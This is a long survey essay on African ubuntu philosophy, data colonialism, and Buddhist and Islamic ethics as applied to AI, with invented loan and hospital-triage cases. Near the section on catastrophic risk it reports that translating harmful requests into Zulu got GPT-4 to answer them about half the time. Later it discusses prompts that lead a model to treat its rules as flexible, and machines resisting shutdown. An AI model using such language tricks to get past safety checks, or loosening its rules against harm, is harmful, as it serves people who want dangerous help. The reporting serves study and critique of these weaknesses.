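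Ubuntu means "humanness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, such as Zulu. People usually explain it with the saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". Philosophers read the saying as a claim of relational personhood, which holds that one is a person through relations with others and not by individual reason alone.

Wareham (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, separates two meanings of "person". In the threshold sense, a person is anyone with full moral rights. In the other sense, which he finds more common in African thought, being a person is an achievement, and people can be better or worse at it. President Kaunda of Zambia once puzzled his guests by calling Margaret Thatcher "truly a person", which he meant as high praise. Wareham knows of nobody who wants to take away the rights of people who fall short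 of personhood in this second sense.

The Soviet philosopher Ilyenkov also thought that people become what they are through others, but he was explaining how children learn to think, whereas ubuntu is mainly about how people become good. He drew on Marx, while ubuntu comes from southern African tradition.

Ubuntu originated outside the English-language debate on AI, although Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, writes that the saying became its popular definition only in the early 1990s. But scholars have worked out ubuntu's application to AI largely in English and often in Europe. Wareham, Arthur Gwagwa and Cindy Friedman, for example, all wrote about it at Utrecht University in the Netherlands.

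### Applying ubuntu to AI

Mhlambi, in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), argues that AI developed out of a Western view that reason is what makes someone a person. Wright (2020), summarising the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, writes that a person in Mhlambi's account must serve social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Someone who damages these is *akumuntu lowo*, "not a person", but can regain personhood. Predictive policing fails this standard because it reduces people to data points and cuts them off from their communities. Mhlambi concludes that the harms of automated decisions are fundamentally violations of relational personhood.

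The historical part of this argument fits early AI fairly well, since Simon and Newell modelled thinking as solitary problem-solving, but it fits current systems less well because they learn from the writing of millions of people. The rest of Mhlambi's argument doesn't depend on it, because a policing program can damage a neighbourhood whatever its designers believed about persons.

*The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion* (Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard, 2022) makes the more modest proposal of keeping the usual principles, such as justice and privacy, and using ubuntu to decide how to apply them. European guidelines, for example, interpret justice as sharing the benefits of AI fairly. Gwagwa and colleagues reply that the wealth still goes to a few countries that also profited from earlier industrial revolutions, and that Africans should be asked on what terms they want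 to take part. Gwagwa had attended United Nations workshops in Ghana and Tunisia where Africans also called for human control of technology, so concern about control was not confined to rich countries.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, uses African values to attack a particular design. In a chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), he gives four reasons why AI should not maximise utility, meaning the total well-being of everyone affected:

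- *Dignity.* A self-driving car with two dying passengers may not run over a pedestrian to reach the hospital in time, even though that would save two lives at the cost of one.
- *Groups.* If foreign powers enslaved a small people to mine minerals, a utility-maximising weapon would side with the enslavers as long as enough foreigners benefited.
- *Family.* A household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if the visitor is younger and healthier.
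- *Self-sacrifice.* A hungry mother may give her food to her son even if she would benefit more from eating it. Utilitarianism forbids this.

The first and last reasons are not specifically African. Metz accepts that followers of Kant would agree with them, and he takes some of the arguments behind them from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The AI he objects to, which maximises human well-being, is unusual in practice because companies mostly train AI to maximise something narrower, such as viewing time. But his objections apply more strongly to a system that maximises viewing time, because that goal provides even less reason to respect dignity or family ties.

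Writers who start from ubuntu reach different conclusions about robots and AI. In *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, Friedman (2022) argues that people become moral by practising equality, reciprocity and solidarity, and that someone who spends the day with a robot companion misses this practice because a robot can offer none of the three. Wareham applies Metz's theory that full moral status depends on being able to take part in harmonious relationships, both giving and receiving care, and concludes that an AI system could in principle be a person in the threshold sense.

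These positions are compatible because Friedman discusses existing robots and Wareham discusses possible ones. But chatbots already talk as if they cared about their users, and Tondl's warning about machines that only seem to think applies at least as strongly to machines that seem affectionate.

### A refused loan

An invented case shows how a relational test differs from one based on individual rights. A market trader uses a phone app to ask for a loan of 10,000 shillings, on which she would repay 11,000 a month later. With her permission, the lender's program reads her contacts and finds that many of her friends have defaulted on loans. Applicants with such friends repay 85% of the time, while other applicants repay 95% of the time. The lender's expected profit per loan is:

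- friends who repay: 0.95 × 11,000 − 10,000 = 450 shillings
- friends who default: 0.85 × 11,000 − 10,000 = −650 shillings

The program therefore refuses her, along with everyone like her, although 85% of them would have repaid.

The lender's refusal passes an individual-rights test if the applicant agreed to the use of her data, received an explanation, could appeal to a human, and was not treated worse by the program because of her sex or ethnicity.

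*Just the beginning for ubuntu* (Metz 2014) divides ubuntu into two elements, sharing a way of life with others and caring about the quality of their lives, which can serve as the relational test. The refusal fails on both because her friends never agreed to let their debts count against her, and she can now improve her score by dropping the friends who are in trouble.

A defender of individual rights can answer the first complaint by also requiring the friends' consent. *Beyond a buzzword* (University of Cape Town, 2025) finds that many authors invoke ubuntu without changing the analysis, but makes an exception for consent and privacy, because one person's data affects other people. The second complaint is harder to restate in terms of rights, since nobody has a right to her friendship.

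The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the lender offers loans to groups of five such traders, who promise to cover one default among them. If defaults are independent, each group has 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 defaults on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.556, so the group covers an average of 0.556 defaults and the lender bears the remaining 0.194. The lender expects to receive (5 − 0.194) × 11,000 ≈ 52,870 shillings for the 50,000 it lent, a profit of about 574 per loan.

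All five traders get their loans, and they have a reason to help one another. But they take over an expected cost of about 6,100 shillings per group from the lender, and a flood at the market could ruin them all at once. Each must also show the others her debts. The relational test favours the scheme, while someone who puts privacy first would hesitate.

| What the lender does | Individual-rights test | Relational test |
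|---|---|---|
| Refuses her because of her friends' defaults, with her consent and an appeal | Passes | Fails |
| Refuses her because of her own missed payments, by the same rule for everyone | Passes | Probably passes |
| Lends to five traders who guarantee one another | Doubtful | Passes if joining is voluntary |
| Phones her friends to shame her into paying | Fails | Fails |

The second row is based on Metz's discussion of state offices that treat people as numbers. He accepts that such offices lack some ubuntu, but argues that impartial rules let them meet the needs of many more people and prevent officials from favouring those they like. A private lender can use this defence only if its rules serve borrowers as well as shareholders. Metz's view implies that automated decisions are not wrong merely because they are impersonal, a more lenient position than Mhlambi's.

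The last row describes a real practice. In 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner fined digital lenders that had taken phone numbers from borrowers' contact lists and harassed those contacts.

### The objections to ubuntu

Yilma mainly objects that ubuntu is vague. A developer who learns that a person is a person through others still doesn't know what to build. The loan example suggests that ubuntu can give definite verdicts, but only once someone has chosen a version of it. Someone who valued a community's harmony above its members' feelings might approve of phoning the trader's friends, since communities have long used shame to enforce obligations.

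Yilma also doubts that one southern African word can represent the 55 countries of the African Union. Metz excludes the Arab north from what he calls African ethics. Even South Africa's final constitution does not mention ubuntu, though the interim constitution of 1993 did.

The most sweeping attack on ubuntu came from two philosophers in South Africa, Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013), whose *The end of ubuntu* called its promotion a project of the new black elite. According to Metz, they argued that politicians tell a story in which Africans lived in harmony until Europeans came and can now do so again, and that such stories silence people who have another idea of how to be African. They also argued that ubuntu needs small, close communities, which industry and city life have largely destroyed.

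Metz conceded the point about politicians, but replied that misuse does not refute an idea. Some people have used the theory of evolution to justify abandoning the poor, and the theory is still true. He also pointed out that ubuntu cannot apply only to villages where everyone knows everyone, because hospitality to strangers is central to it. He suggested modern equivalents of old customs, such as a government building a dozen homes around a shared play area so that neighbours help raise one another's children. Matolino was not persuaded, as he explained in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu* (2015), and Adeate (2022) has since extended Matolino's scepticism.

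Metz has the better argument about whether ubuntu can work in a city. But he is defending a theory he constructed himself, essentially that wrong actions are unfriendly ones. It may be a good theory, and its African sources do not make it worse, but it cannot count as a description of what Africans in general believe.

Dissenters are still at risk, because a community that can declare someone "not a person" has great power over members who disagree. An AI system that scored people's service to the community would increase that power. Wareham's distinction offers some protection, because people keep their rights however badly others judge their character. A relational test should therefore supplement individual rights rather than replace them.

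### Data colonialism

The British sociologist Nick Couldry and the Mexican-born media scholar Ulises Mejias proposed the idea of data colonialism in 2019. They hold that taking data from human life continues the appropriation practised by historical colonialism. Their argument has five steps:

1. Colonisers took land, minerals and labour as if these were free for the taking.
2. Technology companies now treat human life in the same way, by arranging for people to conduct their friendships, work and health care through devices that record them.
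3. Official language disguises the taking. Couldry and Mejias compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it.
4. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, receive most of the profit and gain power over the people they record.
5. Colonial wealth helped to make industrial capitalism possible, and the appropriation of data is preparing another stage of capitalism.

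The third step is probably the most persuasive, because hardly anyone reads terms of service. The first two are weaker, because someone whose land is taken no longer has it, while someone whose phone call record is copied by a company loses only privacy. The thesis applies to Americans as much as to Kenyans, so it does not by itself explain why Africa is a special case.

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, published "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" in 2020. According to Gwagwa and colleagues, she argues that corporations now drive colonialism, as governments once did. One of her examples is Facebook's project to map where Africans live. Facebook presented it as humanitarian aid, but Birhane objected that the company was giving itself authority over knowledge about a whole continent.

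Paola Ricaurte, who works in Mexico, focused more on ways of knowing than on profit. She argued in 2019 that turning life into data imposes one way of understanding the world and pushes aside others, including those of indigenous peoples. Researchers in India have similarly found that American methods of measuring fairness do not fit Indian society.

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac turned such criticism into a programme for AI researchers in "Decolonial AI" (2020). They asked developers to examine the political assumptions in their technical work, to learn from the people they usually instruct ("reverse tutelage"), and to help affected communities organise themselves. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, one of the companies the critique concerned. In "At the Tensions of South and North" (2022), Png argued that inviting more people from poor countries to existing meetings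 was not enough, and proposed restructuring AI governance to give them substantial roles.

### Who labels the data and who writes the rules

The best-known evidence about labour comes from Nairobi. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the American company Sama to label passages describing violence and child abuse. Sama's Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama said this fee also covered supervisors and other costs. Although the work was unusual, the pay was not out of line with wages in Nairobi, where the minimum for a receptionist was then $1.52 an hour. Workers told the magazine that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the figure at 70.

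The labels trained a filter that helped keep such material out of ChatGPT. The work was therefore AI safety work, and it protected users worldwide but harmed the Kenyans who read the passages. In a lawsuit over similar work for Facebook, a Nairobi psychiatrist diagnosed more than 140 former moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. They were suing for compensation, so the figure does not measure how common the disorder is among all moderators, but so many diagnoses are hard to dismiss.

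The evidence usually cited on AI ethics rules is a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who analysed 84 sets of guidelines. More than a third came from the United States and Britain. Gwagwa and colleagues note that African and South American countries appeared only through international organisations. Jobin's team searched in a few European languages and may have missed some documents, but many African governments publish in English or French, so the language limit is unlikely to explain their absence. The survey also predates most African AI strategies.

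Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, but less than 1% of widely used training data reflects them, according to Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*.

### Is "colonialism" the right word?

Critics of the analogy object that colonisers enslaved and killed people, while a user who clicks "I agree" faces nothing comparable. Using the same word for both may make colonial violence seem milder than it was. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing how colonialism took resources and justified taking them, not how brutal it was. Others point to violence elsewhere in the industry. Gwagwa and colleagues mention cobalt from Congo, where armed groups have fought over minerals for decades.

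The analogy can also hide the role of African governments. Uganda's police bought a network of facial-recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei and used it to find people after the protests of November 2020. SSRC's *Flows Before Borders* (2026), a lecture on AI seen from Africa, makes the related point that the rivalry between the United States and China does not divide the continent neatly by territory or ideology. Defenders of the analogy can point out that European empires also ruled through local chiefs and kings, but those chiefs answered to the empire, whereas the Ugandan government was Huawei's customer.

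Calling AI's harms in Africa colonial affects the choice of remedy. If the problem is foreign control, Africans should own the companies and the data. That would keep more of the profit in Africa, but a Kenyan-owned lender could score traders by their friends, as an American one could. Low wages and one-sided contracts are bad whether or not they are colonial, and there is stronger evidence for them than for the comparison with colonialism.

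### Two African views of catastrophic risk

Many critics of data colonialism regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist born in Ethiopia, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, she and three of her co-authors on the paper replied that a focus on hypothetical dangers was drawing attention away from exploited workers and the concentration of power.

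Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this claim in 2025, in experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and false information. This is good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at once. It is weak evidence about governments and foundations, which have limited budgets, and no evidence about opinion in Africa.

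*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a paper on the website of Stellenbosch University in South Africa, disputes the claim that people should accept more climate change now to build a superintelligence that will solve it later. It concludes that there is too little reason to expect such a machine soon enough to justify substantial risks. Jonas reached a similar conclusion with his rule that people may never stake everything on an improvement.

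The ILINA Program in Nairobi, founded by the Kenyan lawyer Cecil Abungu, trains Africans to work on catastrophic risk. Small groups in South Africa and Latin America do similar work. In 2023 Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan criticised the assumption that poorer countries can only be bystanders. They argued that these countries matter because of how companies build and sell advanced models, and because such countries have influenced international rules before. Africa has a precedent in nuclear disarmament, where South Africa dismantled its weapons and a 1996 treaty made the whole continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

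Africa has its own stake in the outcome, since a pandemic started with the help of AI would probably kill more people where there are fewer hospitals. ILINA's vocabulary comes largely from the English-language debate, but its argument about the influence of poorer countries is less familiar there.

Neglect of African languages has also created risks for people who don't speak them. In 2023 three researchers at Brown University in the United States translated harmful requests into Zulu, and OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers about 53% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that the two camps have more in common than their quarrel suggests, because better Zulu data would have served people in South Africa and also removed a weakness that anyone with a translation program could exploit.

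### African policy

African governments have mostly taken their AI ethics from international guidelines. Yilma examined the strategies of Mauritius, Egypt, Ghana, Benin and Rwanda, and found ideas resembling ubuntu only in Benin's. It doesn't use the word "ubuntu", but its key concepts include people, the planet, peace and solidarity. Mauritius, which published Africa's first national AI strategy in 2018, modelled it on strategies from mainly OECD countries. Egypt's 2023 charter lists the same principles as the OECD's. Yilma calls the OECD principles Western, which is slightly imprecise because Japan's earlier work at Takamatsu helped lead to them.

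Outside funding may also have had some influence. The German government paid for a blueprint for African AI strategies. South Africa led work on the blueprint, and Ghana relied on it heavily. It does not mention ubuntu, even though ubuntu is a southern African idea.

International bodies have been more receptive. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics includes a passage on living in interconnected societies. One of the drafters says they added it partly to reflect ubuntu. Six of the 24 experts who wrote the recommendation came from Africa. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights named ubuntu in a 2021 resolution, but in a draft study of April 2025 it left states and other "stakeholders" to identify African values.

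The African Union's continental AI strategy, adopted in July 2024, calls for ethical guidelines by 2030 that respect "values such as Ubuntu", but does not explain what respecting them would require. Earlier that year, the Union's expert panel had recommended defining an African AI ethics, and Yilma finds that the final strategy retreats from that recommendation.

African governments have shown more interest in money and computing power. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, they called for a $60 billion African fund for AI. At the first international AI safety summit in 2023, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm. Kenya was also the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

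## Buddhist and Islamic ethics applied to AI, 1974 to today

In Ubuntu philosophy, people become persons through others. Buddhists go further and deny that anyone has a fixed self. Muslim jurists start from a list of human interests that they believe God's law protects. The Buddhist and Islamic ideas are many centuries older than computers, so only their application to machines could have come from the English-language debate.

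Three Buddhist ideas matter most here. According to the doctrine of no-self, what people call "I" is a changing bundle of sensations, thoughts and habits with no permanent owner. Dependent origination means everything exists because of conditions and ends when they end, as a flame does when the wax runs out. Suffering ranges from toothache to vague dissatisfaction, and Buddhists trace it largely to craving, the wish to hold on to things that change. Someone who accepts these ideas cannot object that a machine lacks a soul, because in this view people lack one too.

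### Mori and the robot's buddha-nature

In *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori argued that robots have buddha-nature, which Buddhists usually understand as the capacity for enlightenment. Mori is best known for the "uncanny valley", his 1970 idea that robots become unsettling when they look almost human. In the book, he recalls a young man asking him where in the body buddha-nature is. Mori knew that the Buddha had ascribed it to all things, which must include robots, but he had never knowingly put it in one. He found his answer in Dōgen, a thirteenth-century Zen master, who taught that buddha-nature fills everything and is not an organ. Mori called it the law that moves everything, and reasoned that because people arise from it, the machines they make do too.

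While driving to work, Mori noticed that the car moved as he wished only if he moved his hands and feet as the car required. He concluded that anyone who controls a machine is also controlled by it. A thermostat likewise changes a room's temperature, which in turn switches the thermostat. He added that he could build a robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low, which would give it something like hunger. In Moscow, Andryushchenko had argued that only living things have needs, but this robot would at least behave as if it had one.

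The thermostat is a stock example in cybernetics, Wiener's field, so that part of the argument probably comes from there. The Buddhist interpretation seems to be Mori's own. Frederik Schodt, an American writer who first interviewed Mori in 1986, reports in *The Metaphysical Can Opener* (2020) that robot research led Mori to Buddhism because he had to understand how the parts of a body relate to the whole and to the universe around it.

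Mutual control describes driving fairly well, but it doesn't help a driver whose brakes have failed. Mori treats accidents and pollution as warnings that people have forgotten to respect the buddha-nature in machines, but an accident is useful as a warning only if people survive it. Buddha-nature also can't settle whether it is wrong to switch a robot off, since rocks and floodwater have buddha-nature too. Kimura (2015), in *Hybridity of robotics and Buddhism*, was puzzled by Mori's statement that a robot is already enlightened. Mori may have meant that a robot has no cravings to overcome, but the same is true of a stone.

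### Suffering, attention and care

In 2020, the Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom proposed a stricter standard, which he called machine enlightenment. In his view, technical and ethical excellence belong together, so a machine is not fully good at its job unless it also helps to relieve suffering. A video recommender that is excellent at maximising viewing time would fail this standard because it feeds craving.

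Taken literally, the standard is seriously flawed, because a machine told only to minimise suffering could do so by painlessly killing everything that suffers. Tsiolkovsky wanted roughly this for imperfect forms of life. Buddhists can answer that their first precept forbids killing, but the machine then has two rules, and somebody must decide what it does when they conflict, for example when a dying patient is in pain.

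Peter Hershock, an American philosopher of Buddhism in Hawaii, is more concerned with attention. He interprets karma as the way people's values and intentions shape the situations they later face. A person who keeps choosing distraction gets a life full of distractions, and recommendation software speeds this up by learning from each choice. Hershock therefore worries less about a machine rebelling than about machines carrying out conflicting human wishes so efficiently that people lose the chance to change course. This Buddhist account of passive loss of control resembles Ellul's, except that Ellul blamed the search for the most efficient method, while Hershock blames the wishes that the machines carry out.

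In 2022 Thomas Doctor, the American biologist Michael Levin and three colleagues proposed measuring intelligence by how far a being's care extends. A tick cares about little beyond warmth and its next meal. A dog may care about its owner and the next few hours, while a human being can worry about strangers in the next century. A bodhisattva, who vows to free all beings from suffering, cares most widely. On this view, a machine that took the same vow would keep becoming more intelligent, because its task has no limit.

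Far-reaching goals are not necessarily kind, since a dictator could also plan for a thousand years. Doctor and colleagues could reply that care means relieving the distress of others, so the dictator's plans don't count as care. But that makes intelligence kind by definition, and Bostrom worried about extremely capable, indifferent machines, which would be just as dangerous if we called them unintelligent.

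### Worshippers and a robot preacher

Mindar, a robot in the form of the Buddhist deity of mercy, has preached at Kodaiji temple in Kyoto since 2019. For *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues surveyed visitors as they left either Mindar's hall or the neighbouring building where a human priest preached. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could give any part of it to the temple. Among the 398 people in the analysis, 68% of those who had heard the robot gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard the priest.

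The two groups differed from the start. Of the robot's listeners, 39% believed in God, compared with 62% of the priest's, and the groups heard different sermons. The gap in donations remained after the researchers controlled for religious beliefs and earlier donations, but they could not control for differences they had not measured.

They therefore ran an experiment at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a robot and a human delivered the same sermon on different days, in random order. The 239 participants rated the robot more than a point less credible on a five-point scale. The researchers estimated from their model that the robot's listeners also gave about 27% less of the five Singapore dollars they had received. This is better evidence, though the experiment lasted only two weeks. Because the researchers randomised days but analysed individual visitors, a few unusual days could have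 affected the result more than the number of participants suggests.

In a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online, and those who believed that an AI program had written it found it less credible. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that they thought a program had less capacity to think or feel. Jackson and colleagues suggest that preachers earn trust by giving things up for their faith, which a robot cannot do. So ordinary worshippers may accept Mori's doctrine that a robot has the buddha-nature and still doubt that it means what it preaches.

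### Contemplative prompts for language models

In *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues added Buddhist ideas to prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave the model 100 requests from AILuminate, a collection of harmful prompts, under seven conditions. They left the requests unchanged in one condition, and in the others added text about emptiness (the idea that nothing, including a goal, has a fixed essence), a two-step exercise in doubting one's assumptions, non-duality (the absence of any real boundary between self and other), mindfulness, boundless care, or all of these together. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

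| Added text | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 (may be chance) |
| Doubting assumptions | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All combined | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The combined gain of 0.96 standard deviations is large, but it is weak evidence of greater safety. Harmfulness counted for 20% of the score, while wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40%. If the answers improved by 38 points on those three and not at all on the rest, the total would still rise by 0.4 × 38 ≈ 15 points. The combined prompt also asked for honesty about uncertainty, care about harm, and compassion, which is close to telling the model the scoring criteria.

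In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked to help someone cheat on a test. With no added prompt, it refused in one sentence, while with a prompt about boundless care it refused with sympathy. Laukkonen and colleagues present the second answer as better, and it probably is, but it is no safer. A fairer comparison would include a secular prompt of the same length that makes the same requests.

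They also found far more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. This is unsurprising, since telling a model that self and other are not separate is almost telling it to cooperate.

Their argument about loss of control is more interesting than the tests. Like Bostrom, whom they cite, they fear a powerful system that pursues one goal rigidly. A bottle-making machine that held its goals lightly would stop when the warehouse filled up, and would have less reason to resist being switched off. But the emptiness prompt also told the model to treat its rules as guidelines "rather than fixed imperatives". A machine that did this might treat the rule against harming people as flexible too. Designers would have to decide which rules should stay firm, and emptiness gives them no basis for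 choosing, because it applies to every rule.

Laukkonen and colleagues accept that a program may not understand emptiness as a meditator does, but they think a working imitation could still help. In *Can AI Facilitate Genuine Nondualist Understanding?*, Krägeloh and Berryman (2026) see a similar gap for human students between reading an explanation of non-duality and being changed by it.

Some Buddhist discussions of AI focus on risks other than loss of control. In October 2025, the Mind & Life Institute, which grew out of the Dalai Lama's meetings with scientists, held a dialogue in Dharamsala, India, on AI. Its announcement listed risks to health, education, work, politics and climate (Mind & Life Institute, 2025).

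### The five ends of Islamic law

Muslim jurists since al-Ghazali (d. 1111) have taught that the law exists to protect five things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. These are the *maqasid*, or ends of the law. *Maslaha*, usually translated as public interest, means benefit that serves these ends. Jurists rank benefits as necessities, needs or enhancements. The scheme lets them judge things that scripture does not mention, such as computers.

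AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, add stewardship and accountability. They draw on Muhammad's teaching that everyone is a shepherd responsible for a flock, and count AI developers as shepherds of everyone their systems affect. Developers must answer to both God and the courts. The prospect of divine judgment may restrain believers whom no court can reach, but other developers will need legal restraint. Islamic law already held physicians liable for foreseeable harm, and AbuTaleb and colleagues want AI developers to be liable in the same way.

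Jurists also hold that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. Jonas's similar rule about the bad prognosis covers only threats to humanity as a whole. The Islamic maxim covers ordinary harms, so Sunstein's objection to precaution is a bigger problem for it, since almost every useful machine hurts somebody, and so does going without it. Jurists deal with this by weighing harms against benefits, on the model of a Qur'anic verse in which wine and gambling have some benefit but greater sin.

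Amana Raquib, a philosopher in Karachi, combines the five ends with virtue ethics. The ends set out what a society should value, and virtues such as honesty and self-control lead engineers and users to act on it. She wants developers to ask why a machine should exist before they ask how to make it fair. She draws on Heidegger and the American philosopher Shannon Vallor, and takes up the Moroccan philosopher Taha Abderrahmane's complaint that modern people surrender to technology and markets while believing they are in charge. Like Hershock, she describes a passive loss of control.

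Her approach leads to an odd argument about driverless cars. She holds that even if they prevented accidents, people would lose the training in responsibility and empathy that driving gives them, and might cause deaths in some other way. But the jurists rank life as a necessity, while that training is surely an enhancement, so by her own scheme a car that clearly saved lives should take priority.

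Ezieddin Elmahjub, a legal scholar in Qatar, doubts that Islamic ethics leads to a single position on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), he distinguishes a reading of maslaha based on welfare from one based on duty. The welfare reading supports building AI wherever it does the most good overall, while the duty reading allows Muslims to refuse a system regardless of its overall benefit. He wants ethical benchmarks for AI to leave room for both.

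This is probably an accurate account of the law, but a benchmark that accepts opposite answers cannot pass or fail many systems. Raquib replied in a *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023). Elmahjub's answer, *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, lists four areas of dispute, including the meaning of maslaha and how jurisprudence applies to AI, so an engineer seeking a rule would first have to choose between the two specialists.

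### A triage case

A hypothetical hospital illustrates how the five ends work. Each year, 200 people with a hidden life-threatening illness arrive at its emergency department. Of these, 160 speak Arabic and 40 are migrant workers who do not. Nurses miss 10% of the cases in each group. A new program misses 5% of cases among the Arabic speakers but 20% among the migrants, because it was trained on Arabic records.

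| Who decides | Arabic speakers missed | Migrants missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Program | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Program for Arabic speakers, nurses for migrants | 8 | 4 | 12 |

If only the total number of lives protected counts, the principle of protecting life favours the program over the nurses. On Elmahjub's duty-based reading, the hospital may not double the danger to migrants to help others. The maxim about preventing harm does not settle the choice, because a missed illness is a harm whether the program or a nurse misses it. But AbuTaleb and colleagues also tell jurists to look for alternatives, and the third option is better than the program on both readings because, although it treats patients differently by language, it gives each group the safer method.

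The remaining ends add conditions. To protect religion, the program must allow for Ramadan, when fasting can change a patient's blood sugar. To protect intellect, nurses must keep practising, or they will lose the skill the third option depends on. To protect lineage, the program must recognise danger signs in pregnancy. Property comes last here, so money saved on nurses' wages cannot justify missed illnesses, but it still matters enough that the hospital may not sell patients' records.

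Accountability matters most once the hospital has seen these figures. If it then used the program on everyone, the extra harm to migrants would be foreseeable, and the hospital should owe compensation even if nobody could explain a particular mistake. A secular ethics committee might well reach the same decision, since the decision depends mostly on the error rates and the five ends serve mainly as a checklist.

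### Fatwas written by machines

A fatwa is an answer to a question about Islamic law, given by a qualified jurist called a mufti. In 2019 Dubai's religious affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, a chat service that used AI to answer common questions about prayer. Chatbots can now discuss almost any religious question, and some Muslims with no scholar nearby have nobody else to ask.

AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that advantage but oppose letting AI issue fatwas on its own. They distinguish transmitting an established ruling, which even a child can do by reading from a book, from applying the law to a particular person. A program may tell a diabetic woman that the sick are exempt from fasting, but it may not decide whether she is sick enough to qualify. They also allow scholars to use AI for research.

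They give several reasons. In tests in early 2024, legal AI tools gave fabricated or false answers 17% to 34% of the time. Newer models seldom invent citations but still misapply real ones, which is harder for a layperson to notice. A mufti can also judge what a questioner needs, explain the reasoning behind a ruling and bear responsibility for it. This last reason is the strongest because it would hold even if the models became more accurate.

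They weigh the benefits less convincingly. They class easier access to guidance as an enhancement, but errors as a threat to religion itself. That is reasonable for someone in Cairo with a mufti nearby, but access could be a necessity for someone who would otherwise have no guidance, and an answer that is usually right may protect religion better than no answer. A ban would also bind only the institutions that accept it, and people would keep asking general-purpose chatbots.

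Jackson's experiments suggest that worshippers may trust machines less than the scholars fear. But the visitors in Kyoto and Singapore were judging a preacher in public. Someone asking an embarrassing question alone may care more about privacy than about whether the adviser believes in God.

In August 2025, Egypt's official fatwa authority held an international conference in Cairo on training muftis for the age of AI. Its leaders believe the technology should assist muftis rather than replace them.

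### Statements from Muslim-majority states

Governments have used the five ends less than scholars have. Qatar's 2019 AI strategy promised ethics rooted in the local context and consistent with international norms, but mentioned Islamic philosophy only in passing. Saudi Arabia's 2023 AI ethics principles, which include fairness, privacy and reliability, would suit almost any country. The 2024 Riyadh Charter, which the Saudi data authority launched with ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, refers more directly to Islamic values.

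Scholars and engineers at a conference in Lahore in December 2021 used the five ends and added dignity as a sixth. They agreed that avoiding harm comes before gaining benefits and that AI must not serve injustice. They also called for national and international controls on large technology companies. Facebook paid for the project through an unrestricted research gift. The organisers reported that the company had no say in the agenda, and the participants' criticism of large companies supports that claim.

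Loss of control entered official statements mainly through international diplomacy. Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration of the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, which mentions unintended problems of control. Religious leaders have also signed a shared text, the Vatican's 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics. Muslim and Jewish representatives joined it in January 2023, and Buddhists and others followed at Hiroshima in July 2024. Its principles, such as transparency and impartiality, are therefore poor evidence of what any one of these religions would have concluded alone.

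### From scripture to engineering, and the standing of machines

Critics of religious rules for AI object that scripture leaves too much to the interpreter. The contemplative prompts, for example, turn emptiness, a teaching about the nature of all things, into advice to hold opinions tentatively. Elmahjub finds support in Islamic law both for and against maximising utility. The same objection applies to secular principles such as fairness, which engineers can measure in several incompatible ways. Religious rules also have a problem of authority, because many of the people an AI system affects do not share the faith. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against imposing one metaphysical system and against companies calling a product compassionate to advertise it.

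AbuTaleb and colleagues advise non-specialists not to use their method of weighing on their own. This guards against misuse, but most people who build AI are non-specialists, so every team would need a jurist.

For most Buddhists, a being matters morally if it can suffer. It doesn't need a soul, since the doctrine of no-self denies that anyone has one. In conversations published in 1992, the Dalai Lama did not rule out that a stream of consciousness might one day enter a computer, perhaps through rebirth. The roboticist Masahiro Mori called for respect towards all machines, whether or not they feel anything.

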